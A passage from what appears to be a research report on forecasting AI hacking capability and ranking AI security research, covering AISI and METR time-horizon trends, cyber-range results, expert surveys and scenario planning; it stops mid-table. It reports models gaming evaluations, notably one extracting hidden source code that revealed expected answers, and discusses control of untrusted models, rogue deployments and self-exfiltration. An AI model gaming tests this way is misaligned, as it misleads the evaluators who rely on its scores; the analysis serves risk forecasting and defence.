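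The tests had become too easy to settle this. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and AISI has few timed human baselines for those six. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed a limit on how much text the model could process. If a model fails no tasks, no data constrain the upper end of the fitted curve.

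AISI also checked whether the 4.7-month estimate depended on any one model. Leaving out one model at a time gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which is reassuring given how few models were included. But this check doesn't test whether a different set of tasks would have changed the estimate. The tasks also cover only some of the skills a real attack needs, and the results don't show how models would perform against defended systems.

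The limit on text has a large effect on the measured horizon. AISI stopped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. For *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, AISI raised the limit to 50 million. The 80% horizon of the best models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, and the trend over the previous year became about 60% steeper. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it is longer than the longest task AISI had reported in May. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models also make better use of extra tokens, so the limit hides some of the growth.

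AISI keeps the low limit so it can compare models over time. A defender should probably plan around the higher limit, because attackers can afford it. In a later AISI test, the median run of an OpenAI model used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. At that rate, 50 million tokens cost about $115.

### METR's software series and the dispute over cheating

METR's series goes back further, and its 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured 14 models. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at seven months, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 days to 89. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. The models themselves had not changed, and METR attributes the differences mainly to the new tasks and to random variation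 between runs.

AISI calculates from METR's data that the 80% horizon for software has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own estimate of 4.7 months for hacking. The agreement supports both estimates somewhat, but less than if they were fully independent, because METR's test also includes cybersecurity tasks.

METR has also run short of hard tasks. It has timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. As Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

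A month later, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gives more than 270 hours, and discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling.

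Counting a cheating attempt as either a success or a failure seems wrong for a defender. An attacker doesn't care whether an exploit follows the rules of a test, so a model that breaks into the scoring system has shown a skill that matters. But it has not shown that it can do the long task, so counting the attempt as a success overstates the model's time horizon. Reporting the cheating as a separate ability would be more useful. AISI also needs to decide how to score cheating, because in July it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

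Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that the people METR timed are a small and biased sample. METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because its testers lack the context that people have in their own jobs. If every time is double what it should be, every horizon is too, but the doubling time does not change. The doubling time is wrong only if the percentage error differs between short and long tasks, which is possible because most of the long tasks rely on estimated times.

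A more serious concern is that results on tidy tasks may not carry over to real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that they don't. He reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse when a task called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

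Hacking is probably closer to the tasks where progress has been fast. An exploit either works or it doesn't, so developers can train models on it with automatic feedback. Deciding which company to attack, or how to stay hidden in its network for a month, is more like the work where models lag. The cyber series is therefore a better guide to how quickly models will learn to break into a system than to how quickly they will learn to run a whole criminal operation.

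### Simulated networks

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many connected steps. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes the two early ranges. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system. In both, the attacker starts with a foothold inside the network and nobody defends it.

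The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10. The later version was also the first model to solve Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. A defender who checks for progress only when a company announces a new model could miss an improvement like this.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, describes how AISI gave three OpenAI models the task with their safeguards switched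 off. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The test was easier than AISI had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a router configuration error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked poorly in the simulation. The models had the narrow goal of recovering one administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. They still had to find their own route, and they did so by running experiments and building tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

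The people who built Zero Energy knew the models well and expected the test to last, but it was obsolete the first time they used it. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, from cursdeguvernare.ro, reports that AISI's forecasts were also too low, even though it had been raising them throughout 2026. A group that waits for a model to pass one particular test should have a harder test ready before that happens.

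### Planning a defence that takes 36 months

Suppose a threat becomes serious when models can complete, 80% of the time, hacking tasks that would take an expert a 40-hour working week. Nobody has shown that the danger starts there, and 40 hours is only a round number for this example. If h is the present horizon, H is the threshold and d is the doubling time, the time until the threat is:

T = d × log2(H/h)

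Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. A 40-hour horizon is 150 times as long, which is about 7.2 doublings. Reaching it would take about 58 months if the horizon doubles every 8 months, or about 34 months if it doubles every 4.7 months. If work on a defence with a 36-month lead time began when the model came out, then at the slower rate the defence would be in wide use 22 months before the threat, and at the faster rate 2 months after it.

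The defence is on time only if the doubling time is at least 36/7.2, or about 5.0 months. AISI's estimate ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months depending on which single model was left out. The choice of which model to exclude can therefore change the result from about 6 months late to roughly on time.

The result depends as much on the starting horizon as on how fast horizons grow. By mid-2026 the best models had 80% horizons of roughly 2 hours or 14 hours, depending on the token limit. The table repeats the calculation for each starting horizon, assuming the team begins when models have that horizon.

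| 80% horizon at the start | Doublings to 40 hours | Threat arrives at 8 months per doubling | Threat arrives at 4.7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes (Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.5 million tokens) | 7.2 | 58 months: defence 22 months early | 34 months: defence 2 months late |
| 2 hours (best models, 2.5 million tokens) | 4.3 | 35 months: defence 1 month late | 20 months: defence 16 months late |
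| 14 hours (best models, 50 million tokens) | 1.5 | 12 months: defence 24 months late | 7 months: defence 29 months late |

The last row is only a rough guide, since it combines a horizon measured with the high token limit and growth rates measured with the low one. On the steeper trend AISI found at 50 million tokens, the threat would arrive even sooner. A team that accepts the 40-hour threshold and starts now would need to cut the lead time or release part of the defence early, for example by restricting agents' permissions while it works on isolating them properly.

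These calculations only extrapolate a trend. To be forecasts, they would also need a probability that the trend will continue, which the panels in expert surveys try to estimate. AISI calls its exponential curve an imperfect model and says that it is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". The 8-month and 4.7-month figures come from two fits made three months apart and are not the ends of a confidence interval. The next two models outperformed both trends.

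Small changes in the growth rate also build up over seven doublings. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.7 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The 40-hour threshold then arrives after about 25 months, and the defence is 11 months late. If each later doubling instead takes 10% longer than the one before, the threshold arrives after about 47 months and the defence is 11 months early.

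METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR attributes about 80% of the increase to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Outsiders can't check that share because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public version of METR's findings. But if METR is right, the process that produced the old trend has changed.

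Growth that will eventually level off can look exponential at first. METR says it does not fit a levelling-off curve because it has seen no slowdown, and because small differences in the early data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. After the Zero Energy test, AISI also said it had no evidence that the acceleration would slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The lack of a slowdown so far is a fair description of the data, but it gives little information about 2029, because a plateau two years away might not show in the measurements yet.

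### Which skill arrives next

A trend in average performance does not show what models will learn to do next. Before anyone was publishing time horizons, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that overall performance improves smoothly as developers make models larger, while a single ability can appear suddenly. They compared this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a particular day.

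For example, the accuracy of GPT-3 models at adding three-digit numbers rose sharply with model size. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters gave the right answer less than 1% of the time. A model with 13 billion parameters was right 8% of the time, and the largest, with 175 billion, was right 80% of the time. The small models' results alone would have given no reason to expect this improvement.

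Part of such a jump can come from counting an answer as correct only if every digit is right, which can hide most of a gradual improvement on individual digits. If a model's accuracy on each digit of a three-digit answer rises from 20% to 43% to 93%, its accuracy on the whole answer rises from about 1% to 8% to 80%.

An attack with many steps works in much the same way, and in that case the jump has real consequences for the victim. If an attacker must complete 32 steps with a 90% chance at each and no retries, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 72% of the time. A modest improvement in the underlying skills could therefore explain the change from GPT-5.6 Sol's complete failure on Zero Energy to GPT-6 Astra's complete success. Evaluators can get earlier warning by scoring the separate steps, as AISI does on The Last Ones.

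Performance on some tasks can also fall while the average rises smoothly. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test. A researcher working on one type of attack should therefore measure models' performance on that attack directly, and use the general trend mainly to decide how often to repeat the measurement.

### Defenders and attackers

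The trends do not measure how AI systems perform against active defenders. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team to notice an intrusion and respond. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on security, said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as adding that they do not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, which might give an alert team time to stop it. Whether the team would notice in time matters a great deal for deciding how much to invest in detection.

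The time horizon also does not show when attackers will start to use a new ability. AISI tested the Astra models without the safeguards that public users face. A real attacker would have to get around those safeguards, or find another model without them, and would need a way into the network. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

Models with downloadable weights give a rough idea of the delay, because users can remove their safeguards. In July AISI found that the best of these were about as good at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Adding 4 to 7 months to the 34 in the first row of the table gives 38 to 41 months, so the 36-month defence would be 2 to 5 months early instead of 2 months late. That extra time applies only to attackers who have to wait for a downloadable model,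 not to a state that steals the weights of a leading one. Other criminals may take years to change methods that still make them money.

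## Surveys of what experts forecast and which security problems they rank first

Predicting whether a measured trend will continue takes judgment, so some surveys ask people for forecasts. Other surveys instead ask researchers which problems deserve funding. Those answers still depend on what kind of AI systems each respondent expects, but the questionnaires don't record those expectations.

### Ranges that cannot all be right

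In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) gave readers a forecasting application he had built, with about 30 questions. He asked for the probability of an event on half of them, and on the rest for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer.

In February 2025, Carlini (2025, *AI forecasting retrospective*) examined the ranges respondents had given. One question asked what percentage of the other participants the best AI system would have beaten in a well-known programming contest. He pointed out that at most half of the ranges will contain the correct answer, whatever it turns out to be in 2027, even though respondents who had no idea could have answered 0 to 100.

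The readers' answers show that they were overconfident as a group, even before the outcome is known. They claimed that each range had a 90% chance of containing the true value. But if no value lies inside more than half of the ranges, the average chance is at most 50%, however likely one thinks each value is. The group as a whole therefore can't be well calibrated, although any one reader may be.

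Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, and he says it affects both people who expect AI to take everyone's job and people who think it is a fad. His readers were volunteers, so experts might do better. A research group can test itself by having each member write down a 90% range for the year a threat will arrive. If four people answer 2027–28, 2028–29, 2030–32 and 2033–40, no year falls in more than two of the ranges, so the group should plan for a wider range than most of its members gave.

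### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a more systematic effort, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public over three years. Superforecasters are people whose past forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions, have been unusually accurate. The experts seem to take the work seriously. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey in the early waves.

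In the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, respondents forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours 6 minutes.

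The experts' median forecast was still slightly higher than that, so the result did not prove it wrong. But 84% of the rise they expected over eight months had happened in 18 days. Anthropic had also announced the model before the survey opened, so panelists were partly guessing how METR would measure a model that already existed.

The panel also forecast when a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 requires the horizon to double about every seven months, but going from there to eight hours during 2030 requires a doubling only every 29 to 39 months. These medians come from separate questions, so perhaps no single panelist held both views, but together they imply a sharp slowdown from 2027. METR's measurements had shown no sign of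 one.

Suppose a threat becomes serious at an eight-hour horizon and, when the survey closed, a team began work on a defence that takes 36 months to reach wide use. The defence would be in wide use in May 2029, which is soon enough under the experts' forecast but too late under the superforecasters'.

### A gap of twenty years

The institute asked how likely it was that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and in which year this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance and a conditional year of 2050. On the same condition, experts gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives unconditional chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the experts' chance of AGI reaches 50% in the late 2050s rather than in 2050. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance,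 with a conditional median of 2047.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects powerful AI much sooner. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was already 2030 when Ord wrote about it in March. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecasters' medians for that milestone about a year and a half closer. An earlier milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

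The two groups define their targets differently. The panel's definition of AGI requires a system that is on sale, costs no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Most panelists must also agree that AGI has arrived. A footnote in the same post describes a different test, which compares AI with top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. Readers had earlier found an error in how the institute framed a question that, like this one, asked panelists to predict the panel's own later verdict, and the institute revised its report.

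The AI Futures milestone doesn't require a product or a vote, which makes an early date more likely. However, it requires AI to match top experts, a higher standard than the 90th percentile. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead clarified in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The panel's question doesn't make this assumption.

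Forecasts can depend heavily on definitions. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They add that framing the same definition differently can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. Two groups that agree about the technology could therefore give forecasts twenty years apart because they use different definitions.

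Forecasters disagree about the pace of AI progress over the next few years, which is what a defender most needs to know. In April, Kokotajlo estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 months, and Lifland estimated every 4.5. From May's horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, those rates reach eight hours at 80% success in October or November 2026, more than three years before the experts' median. Differing definitions may explain much of the gap in AGI dates, but they can't explain this one, because that milestone is defined the same way for everyone.

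### How the AI Futures forecasters get their dates

Until August, the AI Futures model relied on time horizons to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, so the forecasters added two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

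In the simple version of the uplift method, the part of the speed-up above 1 doubles at a constant rate. If u is the uplift today, U the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder and d the doubling time, the time remaining is:

d × log2((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. These give 5 × log2(19), or about 21 months, which puts the date at May 2028. The date depends heavily on today's uplift, and estimates of that uplift vary widely. Anthropic's employees put it at 4 on average in an internal survey, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. The low end of a METR study was 1.04, which would push the date back to spring 2030. METR thought its result was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part, and Lifland and colleagues think Anthropic's employees probably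 overestimate their own uplift.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the parameters for all three methods. They acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift numbers. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60% because it felt too confident.

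On 5 November, METR published its finding that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. Once this milestone is reached, a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given the milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

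Others responded more cautiously to the same report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks it "is missing too much", since Anthropic had removed the most important data. The commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thinks many forecasters were catching up on evidence they should have used months before. Naam draws the opposite conclusion from workplace data, but he uses figures from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic has not released comparable ones. Since the two sides rely on data from different companies, neither can use its data to refute the other.

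A defender can choose a plan without deciding who is right. As Zvi argues, a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback for decisive events that come later.

### What can be scored and what cannot

Nobody can check how well people forecast AGI, because it would arrive only once and has not arrived yet. Sarma and colleagues explain in Chapter 5 of their report why other track records are a poor substitute. Someone who predicts next year's test scores well may be bad at dating events decades away. AI researchers know the technology but are not trained forecasters, superforecasters have the opposite problem, and no evidence shows whose opinion should count for more. An older analysis of 95 predictions about AI found that experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts' predictions, or from predictions that had already failed.

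The chapter rates the signals that planners commonly use:

| Signal | Robustness |
|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High |
| Capital investment | High |
| Direction in which AGI forecasts have moved | High |
| Continued gains from larger models and more data | Medium |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low |

The ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, so a highly rated signal may still predict dates poorly. Computing power, for example, is necessary for better models but doesn't guarantee them.

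The high rating for the direction of forecasts seems too generous. It rests on surveys, prediction markets and models all moving towards earlier dates over five years, but forecasters who share social circles may have moved together for the same bad reason. The direction is also less steady over shorter periods. The forecasts behind *AI 2027* moved later in 2025, and so did others. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) found only one forecaster in its collection who moved to an earlier date that year, but between January and April 2026, everyone in the collection who changed their forecast moved to an earlier date.

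A funder who adjusted the budget after each of these changes would have reversed course at least once during a three-year project. The research group in the invented example should still choose agent limits if news raises the probability of fast growth from 15% to 30%, because agent limits remain the best choice up to about 41%. It should change its choice if the probability rises to 60%. The group can calculate such thresholds before the next report comes out.

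Narrow questions with early deadlines let forecasters build a useful track record. AISI's prediction that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy proved wrong within the year, and anyone can check the answer to the panel's end-of-2026 question. A security group that collected twenty such forecasts a year about particular attacks would soon know which of its members to trust on the questions that affect its work, though not whom to trust on forecasts about 2040.

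### How 53 researchers ranked the problems

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers what to fund. The lead author works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a policy research organisation. The team divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 people, most of whom had written papers the team used as examples of those areas. Fifty-three responded between 21 December 2024 and 4 March 2025. About half were academics, and only one gave a government body as their main affiliation.

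Respondents chose the fields they knew and rated the areas within them from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. Importance measures how strongly they agreed that solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. Tractability measures how strongly they agreed that another $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. The survey multiplies the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. The team ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each scale.

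| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Overseeing and monitoring agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
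| 5 | Testing hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
| 15 | Controlling untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 |
| 31 | Security of model weights and keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.63 |
| 34 | Data-centre security | 4.14 | 3.43 | 14.20 |
| 44 | Access control and hardened interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |
| 51 | Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 |
| 58 | Stopping a model from copying itself out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 11.00 |
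| 73 | Stopping attackers from copying a model through queries | 3.00 | 2.67 | 8.00 |
| 76 | Mathematical analysis of how training finds solutions | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

Most of the top-ranked problems involve measurement, such as tests, monitoring and forecasting. Theory of deep learning ranks low. Much of the security engineering ranks in between, with high importance and low tractability.

Access control, for example, scored higher on importance than tests of hacking ability but ranked 39 places lower, because its raters doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much. This definition of tractability favours research that can be done quickly. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend separate, larger programmes of two to five years for security infrastructure. Under the lead-time condition, a low tractability score could be a reason to start at once.

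The exact ranks mean little, because one or two raters could have changed them. Only four people rated prompt injection. If one of them had scored it a point higher on both scales, its promise score would have been 14.0 and its rank about 37th instead of 51st. If two had done so, it would have ranked 21st. The top area had only three importance ratings, all 5s, and a single 4 would have dropped it to third. The scores for monitoring agents are more reliable, because nine people rated that area and largely agreed. Data-centre security had seven raters, but they disagreed more than the raters of almost any other area.

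### Two lists made in other ways

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the 2026 Singapore Consensus in July, based on a meeting in May. Its more than 100 contributors come from 13 countries and include people from AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society. The report lists priorities in each policy area but does not rank them. To counter criminals who use AI to hack, it recommends harder tests of offensive ability, tools that favour defenders, and faster patching of critical infrastructure. Its priorities for agents include confining them to controlled environments, defending them against prompt injection, and monitoring them closely enough to intervene while they run.

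Much of the material added after the 2025 edition reflects what went wrong in the meantime. The contributors made society's resilience to failures and misuse a separate main topic, because incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They gave more attention to models with downloadable weights, and to AI systems that undermine human control or behave differently when they detect a test. They also note that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. For those problems R is already zero, and a researcher can help more by reducing A, the time it takes people to adopt the defence.

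An unranked list is less useful than a ranked one to a team that can fund only one project, but it is easier to get 100 people to sign because nobody's own subject is ranked near the bottom.

Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving, a funder that used to be called Open Philanthropy, asked where one more person would help most. Her shortlist for AI infrastructure security has five problems:

- keeping models secret and protecting them from tampering
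- controlling who may use dangerous abilities
- verifying what computing power is being used for
- getting work safely out of AI systems that nobody fully trusts
- preventing, detecting and responding to rogue deployments, in which a model runs outside its developer's control

She leaves out tests of hacking ability and the protection of critical infrastructure because she thinks both, though important, already have enough money, people and attention compared with the rest. By her estimate, about 120 people have done significant work on the shortlist, equivalent to 40 to 60 working full time, while 150 to 200 work on securing critical infrastructure. She arrived at these numbers by listing organisations and estimating how many people at each were involved, and she describes her investigation as relatively shallow.

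Chaver also notes that policy organisations propose solutions, which companies may eventually adopt, but that few groups outside the AI companies turn these proposals into something that works. A ranking of topics would miss this gap. A researcher with engineering skills might therefore add more by developing an existing proposal than by starting another line of research.

### Which priorities depend on autonomy

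All three lists include some form of monitoring and restricting agents. O'Brien's respondents ranked monitoring 4th and control of untrusted models 15th, the Singapore contributors want agents confined and watched, and two of Chaver's five problems concern AI systems that their developers can't trust. This partly supports choosing agent limits in the invented example. Tests of hacking ability also have broad support, and Chaver objects only to sending more people to work on them now.

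Other priorities depend more on how autonomous AI systems become. If people continue to check most of what models do, rogue deployments will be rare and companies will have little need for ways to use untrusted AI workers. If agents do most of an AI company's research, the company's control of its own systems could depend on solving both problems. Chaver says her list matters most if AI becomes dangerous before anyone has worked out how to align it with human intentions. But she thinks the work depends less than other safety research on how AI systems are built, so it would stay useful if something else replaced language models.

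How high a priority it is to protect model weights depends less on how autonomous models are, since a state might want to steal a very capable model even if that model could do nothing without supervision.

Prompt injection becomes more harmful as AI systems gain autonomy, which may help explain why it ranked 51st. The survey defined importance by 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. In early 2025, a hidden line of text that tricked a chatbot was very unlikely to cause either, but a worm that spread among millions of agents with access to payments might. The raters could have been right about the systems that existed then, and their ranking could still be a poor guide for someone starting a three-year project.

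The survey also dropped tests of how well AI can automate AI research, because too few people had rated them. Less than two years later, METR's study of that subject at a single company led the AI Futures Project to change its forecast within a week. Planners can't use a survey's ranking to learn that an area matters if hardly anyone in the sample works on it.

### Who answers, and what is in fashion

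The survey invited people who had published on each topic, so respondents understood the topic but had also chosen to spend their careers on it. They also chose which fields to rate. It is therefore not surprising that 52 of the 53 found at least one area both important and tractable. Because the survey was anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether respondents favoured their own work. They also suspect that the many machine-learning academics in the sample raised the ratings of subjects popular in that group.

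Funding may have a similar effect. The survey report describes four promising areas in detail, and for all four it mentions grants or a call for proposals from Open Philanthropy, the funder that now employs Chaver. A funder that chooses well will support areas that experts also value. But its grants also pay for papers, and researchers are invited to the survey because they published those papers, then rate their own field. Agreement between this survey and Chaver's shortlist is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

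The forecasts that influence these priorities also come from a small group. Mother Jones describes the organisations that mainly fear existential risk from AI as "a small world", and notes that even there most people expect the extreme dangers in a few years rather than a few months. Newcomers who hear mainly from the most alarmed people could mistake their forecasts for the consensus.

A group can partly correct for the influence of fashion by looking at experts' reasons instead of their rankings. An outsider can check a reason such as "attackers already do this and the number of agents is growing", but would find it much harder to examine an average of 4.25 from four people, especially when nobody knows what future they had in mind.

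### Asking for priorities in a stated future

None of these lists shows how the order would change if AI systems turned out more or less autonomous than the respondents expected. An expert who rates a problem's importance at 3.75 may think it deserves that rating whatever happens. Or they may think it deserves 5 if agents become highly autonomous and 2.5 if they don't, and consider the two futures equally likely. The survey records 3.75 in both cases, but the case for working on the problem depends on autonomy only in the second.

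The closest thing to a conditional survey is a pilot that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. METR (2025) asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate, and how society would be affected, if AI systems achieved certain hypothetical test results. It did not ask about research priorities. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions because knowing that an event has a 20% chance is of little use to planners unless they also know how their decisions would change that chance.

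A survey of security priorities could use the same design. It would describe three futures, in which AI capabilities plateau, grow steadily or grow fast, and ask each expert to score the importance of a dozen problems in each. Instead of the question about $10 million, it would ask for separate estimates of how long the research and its adoption would take. A group could use the answers to fill in a regret table and check the lead-time condition without first agreeing on a forecast.

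With a dozen problems, each expert would give 36 importance scores and 24 time estimates, which is manageable. With 105 problems, there would be too many to ask for. The experts would also have to imagine the same three futures, so each future would need a description of what the AI systems can do, who controls them and what attackers have access to. Given only a label such as "fast growth", one expert might picture better coding assistants and another a company run almost entirely by agents.

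## Scenario exercises with one detailed forecast and with sets of contrasting futures

Scenario planners describe possible futures in detail, rather than just giving them labels such as "fast growth", and then check how a plan would fare in each. Herman Kahn and his colleagues at RAND wrote scenarios in the 1950s to think about nuclear war, for which there were almost no past cases to learn from. Shortly before the 1973 oil crisis, planners at Shell described a future with much higher oil prices, and many businesses and governments later took up the method. The UK Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to futures thinking and foresight* lists scenarios as a foresight tool, alongside horizon scanning, which means gathering intelligence about what may be coming.

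There is little evidence that scenario planning improves decisions. Shell is the usual success story, but it is one company, and nobody knows how it would have done without the exercise. In *Computational Scenario-based Capability Planning*, Abbass, Bender and colleagues (2009) think the greatest benefit is probably that decision makers notice risks and weaknesses they would otherwise miss. That is plausible, but it is the judgment of people who plan for the Australian military, not a measured result. According to *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), by the Government Office for Science, departments across the UK government have used the AI scenarios the office first developed in 2023, which shows that officials want scenarios but not that their policies improved.

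A planner with limited time can write one future in detail or sketch several that differ. AI security has a recent example of each.

### The security forecast behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, through the end of 2027. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement published with the story in April 2025, explains the story's assumptions about theft, hacking and loss of control. The story has two endings, a slowdown and a race between the two countries, and Dean's projections follow the race ending.

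Dean starts from RAND's security levels, which grade a company's protection by the strongest attacker it can stop.

| Level | Attacker | Budget up to | Length of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
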